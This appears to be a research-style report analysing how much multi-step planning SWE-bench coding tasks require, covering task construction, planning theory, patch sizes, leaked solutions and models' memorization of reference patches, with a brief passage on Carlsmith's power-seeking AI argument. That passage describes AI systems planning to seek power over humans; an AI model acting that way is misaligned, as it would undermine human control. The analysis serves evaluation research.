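# How much multi-step lookahead software engineering benchmarks demand

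## What the benchmarks ask for and what lookahead means

A software engineering benchmark is a fixed set of automatically marked programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), takes its tasks from real changes to twelve popular open-source Python projects. An AI system receives a project's source code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. When the benchmark came out, the best model tested, Claude 2, solved 4.8% of the tasks, even when given the files that needed editing. By February 2026 the top score on the most widely quoted version was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

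People often read scores like that as evidence that coding systems plan, meaning that they work out a chain of steps in advance and choose the first step for what it will make possible later. Whether a benchmark requires this kind of planning, even when it involves repairing a project with thousands of files, depends on where its tasks come from and how they are marked.

### From pull request to test result

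Open-source projects keep a public list of "issues", which are bug reports and feature requests. To address an issue, a developer submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes to the project's code (its repository), which the maintainers merge if they accept it. Careful developers also include tests, small programs that check whether the code now works as it should. A merged pull request with tests therefore provides most of what a benchmark task needs: a problem (the issue), a reference solution (the developer's code), and a way to check other solutions (the tests).

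Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file, which left 11,407. For each candidate, they installed the project as it stood just before the pull request, added the new tests and ran them, then added the developer's code and ran them again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed candidates whose tests called a function that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

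The two test runs also determine which tests are used for grading. Tests that failed before the developer's change and passed after it are the "fail-to-pass" tests, which check that the problem is gone. Tests that passed both times are the "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that nothing else broke. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The system under test gets the issue text and the old state of the repository, but not the tests or the developer's change, which researchers call the reference patch or gold patch. It must submit its own patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The grader restores the old repository, adds the tests, applies the submitted patch and runs both groups of tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The share of tasks resolved is the resolve rate, which leaderboards report.

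OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a task from the algebra library sympy as a model example. According to the issue, the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression.

Two smaller subsets of SWE-bench matter as much as the original. One is Lite, a 300-task version that the maintainers created to make evaluation cheaper. They excluded every task whose reference patch edits more than one file, creates or deletes files, or contains more than three separate blocks of changed lines, then sampled from the rest.

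The other set, Verified, has 500 tasks and was made to address a different complaint, that many of the original tasks were unfair. One of those tasks is based on an issue about a scikit-learn function that ignores its `copy` setting. To pass the hidden test, a solution must produce a deprecation warning with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers chose in a discussion the system never sees. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them.

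Verified became the standard set. OpenAI later audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, from the project pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions. The 2023 filter should have caught this kind of task. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce reference patches or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and it stopped reporting Verified scores. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

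### Agents, scaffolds and fixed pipelines

A language model on its own only produces text. To search a repository or run a test, it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and prompts and decides what happens after each reply. A benchmark score always measures the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on Lite depending on the scaffold.

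For this report, the most important difference between scaffolds is who decides the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, from "workflows", which run the model through "predefined code paths". An agent is a language model in a loop that chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. A fixed pipeline is a scaffold in which a programmer has set the sequence of stages in advance, so the model never decides what to do next.

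Epoch AI's standard set-up is a plain example of the loop. The model takes one action and sees the output, then takes another, with one tool for shell commands and two for viewing and editing files. (Epoch also deletes the part of the project's version history that postdates the issue, so that the model cannot look up the human fix.) On the sympy bug, an invented run of such an agent might go like this:

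1. It searches the repository for `kernS` and finds the definition in a file called `sympify.py`.
2. It opens the file and sees that one line reads `kern` in every case, while the line that gives `kern` a value sits inside a conditional block that does not always run.
3. It writes a three-line script that calls `kernS` on the text from the issue, and gets the same crash.
4. It moves the offending line inside the block, runs the script again, and gets the right expression.
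5. It runs the existing tests for that file, sees them pass, and submits.

The trajectory is the full record of those actions and their outputs. In this run, each output points fairly directly to the next action, so the agent did not need to think about the fourth step while taking the first. A real agent may well think more than that, or spend fifty turns making little progress.

A fixed pipeline might instead prompt the model to list the files that look relevant to the same bug, show it those files and request several candidate patches, then run some tests and keep the best candidate. If the model picks the wrong file, it can't go back and search again unless the programmer wrote that step in. The programmer did any planning about the order of work before the issue arrived.

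Both kinds of system produce patches, and the grader evaluates them the same way. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard includes simple agent loops, systems that retrieve relevant files and feed them to a model, and systems that make several attempts and review them. The SWE-bench site now defaults to a view in which every model runs in the same small scaffold, to allow a more direct comparison of models.

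### Lookahead and the five things called "long horizon"

Lookahead depth is the number of future steps a system evaluates before choosing its present one. A programmer who opens a file because it appears in an error message has looked zero steps ahead. A programmer has looked three steps ahead if they reject a new database layout after tracing its effects on the storage code, then on the programming interface (API) built on that code, and then on the client program that calls the API. A myopic policy always takes the step with the best immediate score, regardless of what follows. Its main risk is reaching a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable or reachable only with great effort.

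Depth in this sense describes a system. A task's lookahead demand is the smallest depth with which a system can solve it reliably, given the step scores, feedback and retries available. The demand depends a good deal on those conditions. For the sympy bug, the agent has an input that reproduces the crash in a second, and it can easily undo its edit. If it couldn't run code and had only one attempt, it might benefit from looking further ahead on the same bug.

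The phrase "long-horizon task" tends to conflate lookahead with length. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five quantities that go by that name: the fewest actions that would suffice, the number of separately checkable stages ("work exposure"), the length of the longest chain of stages that build on one another ("dependency depth"), the length of the agent's run, and the amount of earlier history the model can see. It illustrates the difference between work exposure and dependency depth by contrasting a hundred independent renames with a migration in which a change to a database schema forces changes in the storage code, then the API, then the client.

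| What "long" might count | A hundred independent renames | Schema, storage, API, client |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest necessary actions | Possibly one, if a single command does them all | Probably a handful |
| Work exposure | 100 stages | 4 stages |
| Dependency depth | 1 | 4 |
| Length of the run | One command or hundreds of turns, depending on the agent | Grows with every failed attempt |
| Visible history | Whatever the scaffold keeps | Whatever the scaffold keeps |

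The renames are 25 times as long as the migration by work exposure, but only a quarter as long by dependency depth. The last two rows hardly describe the task, since an agent that repeats a failed command turns a short task into a long run. The upper rows are also less reliable than they look. Peng and colleagues stress that the number of stages and the depth of the chain both depend on how somebody divides the work, and that finding the fewest necessary actions requires an oracle, an expert demonstration or a formal specification.

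No row of the table determines how much lookahead a task demands. The renames demand none, because no rename affects another. The migration has a dependency depth of four, but a myopic policy could finish it by changing and testing one stage at a time, from the schema to the client, if the order of the stages is plain and each has its own test. The migration does demand lookahead if two schemas both pass the checks at the first stage, one of them makes the API unworkable at the third, and going back takes a lot of work. The right choice of schema then depends on something that only shows at stage three. Even a two-step task can demand lookahead. If a system has to copy a database column's contents elsewhere and delete the column, it loses the data by deleting first.

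Evaluators also often describe a model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Peng and colleagues accept this as a guide to the scale of work a system can take on. But two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ in every row of the table, and also in how much lookahead they demand. A falling success rate on longer tasks does not show that planning has failed either, since more stages mean more chances of an ordinary slip. Peng and colleagues propose a statistic, the horizon residual, that compares success on the whole task with the success rate expected from its separate stages.

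### Demanding lookahead, using it and revealing it

Arguments about planning in coding agents often conflate three questions: whether a task requires lookahead, whether a given system uses it, and whether that use would show up in the score. The answers can differ. Suppose one agent plans the whole sympy repair before editing a file, while another just follows the error message, and both pass with the same one-line change. The first agent used lookahead that the task didn't require, and the two have the same resolve rate.

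A model can also produce the same patch from memory. Given a Django task's identifier and a fragment of the issue title, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix in the reference patch, including the exact new condition on the username and password. A model that can do this may pass the task without foresight or much debugging.

Solving tasks consistently is good evidence of lookahead if the tasks cannot be solved reliably without looking several steps ahead, and if recall and repeated guessing cannot substitute for it. Otherwise, a high score is compatible with almost any depth of lookahead. Low scores are also hard to interpret. When more than half of a batch of tasks that models keep failing turn out to be faulty, failing them is little evidence of poor lookahead. Trajectories can help show whether a model used lookahead, but a plan written at the start of a trajectory may not have influenced the actions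 that followed.

The distinction also matters outside software. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out an argument that advanced AI systems might seek power over humans. One of its conditions is "agentic planning", which means that the systems "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", and do so "on the basis of models of the world". *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by 80,000 Hours, says that companies already build systems that make and carry out plans, and Anthropic describes agents, with coding agents as a leading example, as systems that "plan and operate independently". Carlsmith's condition requires no particular algorithm or minimum planning depth, but it excludes a system that generates plans without using them to choose its own actions. Carlsmith also warns that a language model's outputs "need not tell us directly" whether it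 is planning.

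## Theory: when step-by-step choice is enough and when it fails

A coding agent can take steps that each look sensible and still end up with a design that cannot work. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models step-by-step reasoning as a myopic policy, one that doesn't look ahead, proves that such a policy can fail by an arbitrarily large margin, and concludes that reasoning is different from planning. The proofs are correct, but how far they apply to repository work depends on where the scores used to choose each step come from and whether the agent can go back and try again.

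### Greedy choice, wide beams and short lookahead

In the model, a state *s* is a complete description of the situation. For a coding agent, this is roughly the contents of the repository plus whatever the agent has read so far. The agent picks an action *a*, and a deterministic transition function T gives the next state, T(s, a). Each step earns a reward, and the return of a run of H steps is the sum of its rewards. The agent also has a step score u(s, a), which rates how good action *a* looks in state *s*.

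In this model, a myopic policy is a greedy one, which chooses each action by u alone. A k-step lookahead policy simulates what could follow each action, adds up the rewards over k steps, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. It assigns zero value to everything after step k. The k steps include the current one, so a policy that looks five steps ahead has k = 6.

Wang and colleagues give an example with only two actions in which the greedy policy fails. The step score ranks *a* above *b*, so the greedy policy takes *a*. Neither action earns a reward immediately, but *a* leads to a state where no further reward is possible, while *b* leads to a state where the next step earns M. The greedy policy therefore gets 0 and the best policy gets M, which can be arbitrarily large.

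Beam search, which keeps the B best partial sequences instead of one, can also fail if it ranks them by their accumulated step scores. For example, if B + 1 decoy actions each score 1 and a good action scores 0, the decoys fill the beam and the search drops the good action before its reward appears.

Counting one more step solves the two-action problem, because a policy with k = 2 adds M to the total for *b*. (Wang and colleagues call this k = 1 in the proposition itself, where they leave out the present step, and count it in their appendix.) But the same trick then works one level up. Cut a long task into segments of k + 1 steps, and let the good path in each segment pay the maximum reward, R_max, only on its last step. The lookahead policy sees a tie at the start of every segment, breaks it with the misleading step score, and takes the decoy path. Its loss over the whole task is at least

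R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 61, a policy with k = 2 misses 20 rewards, one with k = 5 misses 10, and one with k = 11 still misses five. Deeper lookahead reduces the worst-case loss, but any fixed depth fails on a long enough task.

These are worst cases, because the proofs fix the scoring rule first and then construct an environment in which it fails. If we swap the two destinations in the first example, the same greedy policy collects M. The theorems show that myopic policies do badly in some environments, but not whether a Django bug is one of them.

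### The graph experiments and FLARE

To see whether less contrived tasks contain such traps, Wang and colleagues studied question answering over a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things linked by their relations. The agent starts at a node named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. To find the river that runs through a poet's birthplace, for example, it might follow "born in" and then "river". Every question came with a piece of the graph that contained a correct path, so missing information could not explain a failure.

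The four methods compared were greedy choice, a beam search of width eight, lookahead with k = 2, and FLARE, the paper's own method. Before each move, FLARE runs 16 simulations up to three steps deep, with at most eight candidate actions in any state. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each as a whole. FLARE passes those scores back to each path's first action, executes the best first action, and searches again from the new state. The accuracy figures below are averages over four language models and two agent frameworks on three question sets, CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA.

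| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Took a trap on the first move | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead, k = 2 | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE scored 11 to 12 points higher than greedy choice on every set. In one of the two frameworks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE scored 73.9% on CWQ, while the much stronger GPT-4o choosing greedily scored 68.6%. In the other framework, the two were level. The first move mattered most. The strategies did about equally well when Wang and colleagues forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the forced move was a trap.

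WebQSP questions mostly take one or two links and CWQ questions two to four, which is fewer steps than the invented sympy repair takes. So lookahead can matter a lot even on short tasks.

Wang and colleagues labelled a first move a trap if it ranked near the top by step score and led somewhere much worse than an available alternative. A policy that follows the step score will take many such moves, so the 55.6% figure measures how often the step score was misleading in this setting. FLARE both searches deeper and has a model judge whole paths instead of adding up step scores, so some of its lead over plain lookahead may come from the better judging. Every method that looked ahead also had the true transition function, whereas a coding agent must either guess what an edit will do or make the edit and find out.

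### When the step score already contains the future

Wang and colleagues state plainly that they do not assume the step score estimates long-run value. The whole argument rests on this. Let Q(s, a) be the best total return still available if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts perfectly afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that greedily picks the action with the highest Q is optimal, because the number already includes everything that comes later. In the two-action example, Q is 0 for *a* and M for *b*, so the greedy agent picks *b* without simulating anything.

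Most real scoring falls between a useless score and a perfect one. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers the whole range with its definition of an h-greedy policy, which adds the rewards of the next h steps to an estimate v of the value of the state it reaches. This is the truncated lookahead of the theorems when v is zero everywhere, and h = 1 is enough when v is exact. A task's lookahead demand is then the depth at which the remaining errors in v stop changing the first choice, and it falls as the estimates improve.

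Better value estimates are attractive because search takes a lot of computation. With ten plausible actions per step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences to check. Looking further ahead also introduces its own errors. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves that lookahead is more robust than one-step greedy choice to some errors in the value estimate, but the guarantee also depends on how accurately the agent can predict what its actions do. An agent that judges code well but predicts test results poorly might choose worse by imagining five steps ahead than by trusting its first impression.

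The estimates do not always have to be very good. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) enumerated every state in 155 environments drawn from Atari games, procedurally generated games and grid puzzles. They scored each action by the average return from taking it and then acting at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest score was optimal. Although random play is a poor way to finish a game, its average return still contains information about the end of the game, which an immediate reward lacks.

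From this Laidlaw and colleagues derive the "effective horizon", H = k + log_A m, where k is the depth of exhaustive search, m is the number of random continuations from each endpoint, and A is the number of actions per step. Their toy cases separate two things that people tend to lump together. If exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a point at once, it is short. If every correct action earns a point but all the points arrive at the end, it is still short, because random runs that happen to contain more correct actions finish with more points. Delay alone does not create a need for deep search. The hard case is a final result that gives no credit for being partly right, and SWE-bench's all-or-nothing grading is uncomfortably close to it. (An agent that can see individual test results as it works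 is better off.)

Computing these scores requires playing out many continuations, which takes either a simulator or many resets. A trained model might avoid this work by having learned the long-run values during training.

That possibility sounds odd for a language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that nothing in the format rules it out. For any way of scoring complete responses, there is a matching set of next-token scores that produces exactly the same distribution of responses. Each next-token score equals the immediate reward plus a value for the text that could follow,

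q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ exp q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens. This is the Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum. So a model that only ever scores the next token can in principle act on consequences hundreds of tokens away.

This result holds only in principle. The theorem concerns which scores exist, and calculating them exactly requires working backwards from every possible ending. Training only approximates them, and whether it has done so for database layouts or class hierarchies is an empirical question.

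Wang and colleagues also tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which some plausible actions make the goal permanently unreachable. A standard agent that alternates reasoning and action succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded on 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting, with no search tree, reached 77.4%, which is less than one task in 200 behind FLARE. Wang and colleagues say the trained agent has partial lookahead. It may have considered future steps in its written reasoning, or training may have taught it to favour actions with good long-term results without looking ahead, or both. In any case, it nearly matched FLARE without the explicit lookahead that they call necessary for coherent long-horizon behaviour.

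### Subgoals, width and dead ends

Even with poor step scores, a task demands little lookahead if the agent can easily undo its actions, feedback is quick and informative, the parts of the goal do not interfere with each other, and there are no dead ends. Researchers in classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for action sequences in fully specified problems, have defined the last two conditions exactly.

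Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, describes a set of subgoals as serializable if some ordering lets a solver achieve them one at a time without undoing an earlier one. Rubik's Cube breaks this condition because the next move after solving one face will spoil it. Korf took the small 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states, and computed the true distance from each state to the solution, which averaged 8.76 moves. Korf then checked four natural measures of progress, such as the number of pieces already in place, and none had any positive correlation with being closer to the solution. States that looked nearly solved were further away than average.

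Korf notes that the subgoal "get one move closer to the solution" is always serializable, even for the cube, but nobody can recognise when they have achieved it without exhaustive search or an enormous table. Such a table would play the role of the value functions above, and a solver that had one could choose each move greedily and never make a mistake. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) proves a formal version of this idea. Its theorem states that a decomposition into subproblems of "zero width" is exactly a policy that solves the problem, so no search is needed once the subgoals are fine enough and recognisable.

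Width measures how many facts a solver must track together. Lipovetzky and Geffner define it in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* using a simple search that explores outward from the start, one action at a time, and discards any state that does not make some new combination of at most *i* facts true. With i = 1, the search keeps a state only if it contains a fact not seen earlier in the search, while with i = 2, a new pair of facts is enough. If a problem has width w, the search with i = w finds a shortest solution in time that grows roughly as n^w, where n is the number of facts in the problem.

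Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard planning benchmarks into 37,921 problems with a single goal each. Averaged over the benchmark domains, 37% of the problems needed i = 1, 51% needed i = 2, and under 12% needed more. Their search solved 34,627 of the problems without any estimate of the distance to the goal, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762. They conclude that when one of these low-width domains is hard, it must be because several goals have to be satisfied together.

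Even goals that must all hold at the end can often be achieved one at a time. The second search achieves one goal, keeps it, and starts again from there for the next. In a domain called Gripper, it solved all 50 problems with plans that averaged 101 actions, and no stage needed i above 2. A plan of a hundred actions can therefore be found through a series of short, easy searches.

That second search can fail if a problem has dead ends, because it commits to states from which the remaining goals may be unreachable. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of how misleading progress estimates can be in planning benchmarks, distinguishes dead ends from ordinary traps. An ordinary trap has a finite "exit distance", the number of steps a search must go before it finds a state that looks better than the trap, so a policy that looks that far ahead escapes. A dead end that the estimate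 doesn't detect, such as a box pushed into a corner in the puzzle game Sokoban, has an infinite exit distance, so the agent has to recognize it before entering it.

### A storage format with a late cost

Suppose an agent is writing a program that keeps customer records, and at step 1 it must choose among three storage formats. Plain text lines are the quickest to set up. A single JSON file (a common structured text format) takes a little longer, and an indexed database longer still. Steps 2 to 5 add functions to save, load, list and export records, and they go equally well in every format. Step 6 adds a function to change one record among a million within a tenth of a second. The first two formats are hopeless at that, because the program has to rewrite the whole file. With some invented rewards:

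| | Text lines | JSON file | Indexed database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Steps 2 to 5, one point each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Step 6 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | −4 | 5 |

A greedy agent chooses text lines, which score 3 against 1 for the database. An agent that considers k = 5 steps, the current one and four future ones, makes the same choice because text lines still lead, 7 to 5. It chooses the database only at k = 6, a lookahead depth of five future steps, when its total first includes the later penalty for text lines.

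The task demands less lookahead if the agent can detect the penalty earlier. An experienced programmer who reads "a million records" in the requirements might rate the three formats −3, −4 and 5 straight away, and then greedy choice works. An agent without that experience could generate a million fake records at step 2 and time a single change. If this check takes almost no effort, the penalty shows up at step 2, and k = 2 is enough to avoid the trap.

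The agent could also use trial and error instead of planning ahead. Suppose it can reset the project without penalty and run the final speed test at any time. It builds all six steps on text lines and fails, resets, fails again with JSON, resets, and passes with the database, having tried every option in three runs. Its lookahead depth is zero throughout because it learns the result of each choice by carrying it out, not by predicting it. The fixed pipeline Agentless relies on this general kind of generate-and-test for its patches.

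When choices interact, the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of choices. Suppose a program involves six choices, such as its format, how it locks files and how it numbers records, with three options each. If only one combination works and the final test returns only pass or fail, the agent may need up to 3^6 = 729 runs. This is the worst case in the theory of Laidlaw and colleagues, where exactly one sequence of actions is rewarded. By their bound, even a 50% chance of finding it takes about 365 runs.

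If each of the six choices had its own reliable test, as in Korf's serializable case, the agent could settle them one at a time and 18 trials would be enough. Good guesses help almost as much. An agent with an independent 80% chance of picking the right option at each point gets all six right in about 26% of runs, so it would need around four runs on average. The figure of 729 assumes an agent with no programming knowledge, unlike current models, which have a great deal.

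### A repository in a sandbox

Most of these conditions look favourable for an agent fixing a bug in an isolated copy of a repository. Version control can restore any file with one command, and a bad edit affects nobody outside the sandbox. Undo is less complete for running processes, the contents of a test database and other things that aren't files. Some scaffolds cannot save the whole environment partway through and return to it. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) proposes a method for that case. ("Non-serializable" here means that the environment's state cannot be stored, and is unrelated to Korf's subgoals.) The model suggests several candidate actions, a learned estimator predicts the long-run value of each, and the agent executes only the best one. The paper calls this one-step lookahead, though the agent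 chooses greedily on the estimates and never simulates the future.

True dead ends should also be rare, since the agent can always return to the original code. But limits on turns, money or the amount of text a model can read at once may still create practical dead ends. For example, an agent that discovers a bad design with three turns left has too few turns to redo the work.

The goal structure looks easy as well. The median SWE-bench task has a single fail-to-pass test, which resembles the single-goal problems that Lipovetzky and Geffner found to have low width. The comparison is loose, because a repository has no neat list of facts and the patch must also keep about 51 other tests passing. A fix can break one of those tests, just as a twist of the cube can undo a finished face. But the repository includes its existing tests, so the agent can usually see the failure and repair it.

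The analogy with free retries weakens when the agent lacks feedback. In the storage example, three runs were enough because the agent could run the test that decided the outcome. A SWE-bench agent cannot run the fail-to-pass tests. If it builds three versions and can't tell which is right, it has a one-in-three chance of submitting the right one, so it has to write a substitute test from the issue text. For the sympy crash, the issue gives the exact input, so the substitute is nearly as good as the real test. For the scikit-learn task with the unguessable warning message, neither trying more patches nor looking further ahead would reveal the correct wording.

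Where the issue allows a good substitute test, the lookahead demand depends mostly on how many interdependent choices the repair contains. With one such choice, an agent can try the alternatives without looking ahead. With six, and only a final pass or fail as feedback, there are far more combinations than it can try, so it needs good judgement about consequences, whether from explicit lookahead or from training.

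## How small the reference patches are and how much the task gives away

Most reference patches in SWE-bench Verified are only a few lines long, which leaves little room for interdependent choices. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compared patch length with the time estimates OpenAI's reviewers gave when they screened the tasks.

### Minutes and lines

| Reviewers' estimate for an experienced engineer | Tasks | Share of Verified | Mean lines changed |
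|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | not given |

Reference patches in the first three bands change about 13 lines on average. A few long patches probably raise that average, so the typical patch may well be shorter. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The average reference patch changes 1.87 functions.

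The time estimates are less reliable than the line counts. OpenAI asked its reviewers how long a developer would need to decide on a solution and write it, so their estimates apply only to developers who can work out the solution. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had engineers fix six of the issues. Four of the six came from the under-15-minute band, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain warn that six tasks are about 1% of the benchmark and that METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the repositories. An engineer new to sympy might need an hour just to find their way around. Still, three of the four took longer than 15 minutes, and typing five lines can hardly account for the extra time.

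### How selection favours small repairs

Brand and Denain point out that the original collection method favours small, isolated bugs because it keeps only merged pull requests that also change the tests. A large redesign often spans many pull requests and a long discussion, so it rarely produces a single issue with a matching patch and set of tests.

The screening for Verified then removed most of the longer tasks that remained. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 original tasks in OpenAI's random sample, or about 377, would take more than an hour. OpenAI included as many of these as possible before filling the remaining places at random, but only 45 were kept. That is about one in eight, compared with almost a third of all tasks in the sample. A likely reason is that a longer task has more requirements for the issue to leave out and more tests that can be too strict, so at least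 one of three reviewers is more likely to find a serious fault.

SWE-bench Lite's patches are small by design. Besides limiting each patch to one file and capping the number of blocks of changes, its selection rules exclude issues of fewer than 40 words, issues that contain images or external links, issues that refer to other issues or pull requests, and tasks whose tests check error messages. The remaining tasks are short repairs whose descriptions mostly stand on their own. Because of the one-file limit, Lite can't be used to study changes across several files.

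### Multi-file tasks with one-file solutions

Verified does contain some multi-file tasks. Ganhotra, in *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, counted 429 tasks whose reference patch edits one file and 71 whose patch edits more. (Newer suites include much larger changes. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), 30% of tasks modify more than ten files.)

The ten leading systems that Ganhotra compared, all from late 2024, did far worse on the 71 multi-file tasks than on the single-file ones. Amazon's agent, which had the highest overall score, solved 61% of the single-file tasks and 21% of the multi-file ones. At least one system solved each of 29 multi-file tasks, and for 20 of those, at least one system did it by changing a single file, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that the systems couldn't plan a change across several files.

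The developers edited five files for one Django task. Seven systems solved it, and six of them changed only one of the project's own files. For a scikit-learn task, the developers edited two files. The four systems that solved it touched neither, and all made their repair in the same third file.

So the number of files in a reference patch reflects how one group of developers solved the problem, and a fix that changes fewer files may exist. Or the one-file patch may be worse than the reference patch, and the tests too weak to reveal it. Ganhotra leaves open whether some of these one-file patches improve on the human ones, but expects that many would need significant changes before a project accepted them.

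Other evidence suggests that weak tests explain at least part of the pattern. *SWE-ABS* (2026) rechecks passing patches with stronger tests and finds that about one in five is wrong. In a sample of 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, 29 fixed the main case but missed related places in the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grader and would have rejected many of them.

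Both explanations have the same consequence for lookahead, because a benchmark demands only what its tests enforce. If an agent can pass by editing one file out of five, it doesn't have to foresee how changes to the other four would interact, even if a careful developer would. None of the ten systems solved the remaining 42 multi-file tasks. Some of these may require coordinated edits, but some may just have unfair tests, and Ganhotra's counts don't distinguish between the two.

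### What the issue text reveals

An agent has less to work out if the issue contains part of the answer. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classified all 300 issues in Lite by hand and found the exact reference patch in 4.3% of them and a complete description of the steps in another 9.7%. A further 5.0% propose a solution that differs from the developers' and could mislead an agent, and 10.0% lack necessary information, such as the name that the tests expect for a new function.

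Many issues also indicate where the fix belongs. Fewer than 10% identify the exact lines to change, but about half identify the file, which helps a lot in a repository with hundreds of files. The systems that Xia and colleagues compared did best when the issue gave the location in words, next best when it included a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash), and worst when it gave no clue to the location.

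*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) reports a larger problem, which it calls solution leakage. The paper examines 251 patches that passed all the tests, written by an early agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4. For 82 of them, about a third, the solution was already in the issue or in the comments below it. One sympy issue, for example, contained the exact code that the developers later merged. The share was also about a third among the tasks that the agent solved in Lite and in Verified.

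That figure is more than twice the 14% that Xia and colleagues found, but the two studies counted different things. Aleithan and colleagues looked only at tasks the agent had solved, and an agent is more likely to solve a task when it is given the answer. They also counted answers that appeared in the comments. In the set-up that OpenAI describes, an agent never sees the later discussion, so it would not see a fix that appears only in a comment.

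Brand and Denain object to the word "leak" because developers often suggest a fix when they report a bug, and many projects ask for one in their issue templates. They argue that a benchmark without such suggestions would be less realistic. They are right, but an agent that copies a suggested fix still needs no lookahead. Only 14% of tasks contain such a fix, though, far too few to account for a resolve rate of around 80%. In most tasks, the agent has to work out the change itself or remember it.

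### Memory of the repositories and the fixes

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested how much models remember by giving ten of them only the issue text and the project's name, then asking for the path of the file to change. OpenAI's o3 gave a correct path for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On comparable tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including numpy and pandas, the highest score was 53%.

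The relevant path, which is the answer, appears in 27% of Verified issues. When Liang and colleagues removed those tasks, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the outside projects.

Not all of that is memory of particular tasks. A developer who has worked on Django for years could often guess which file handles a login bug, and the 47% suggests models have a lot of general knowledge of this kind. Verified also contains only issues that reviewers found clear, which should make the files easier to guess. It is better to compare two sets that nobody screened for clarity. With issues that mention file paths still included, o3 scored 69% on original SWE-bench tasks outside Verified and 59% on mostly newer issues from the same projects. Knowing how a project is laid out should help about equally with both, so the gap suggests memory of the older tasks.

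Liang and colleagues also gave models only the code just before each change, without the issue text, and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one block of the reference patch word for word in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. A good programmer could sometimes guess a one-line block, so these rates probably overstate memorization somewhat.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much memory adds to the scores by disguising the tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions throughout, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. (Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.) The bug and the tests stayed the same. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect, and on its own lowered the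 rate by 6 to 7 points for three of the models.

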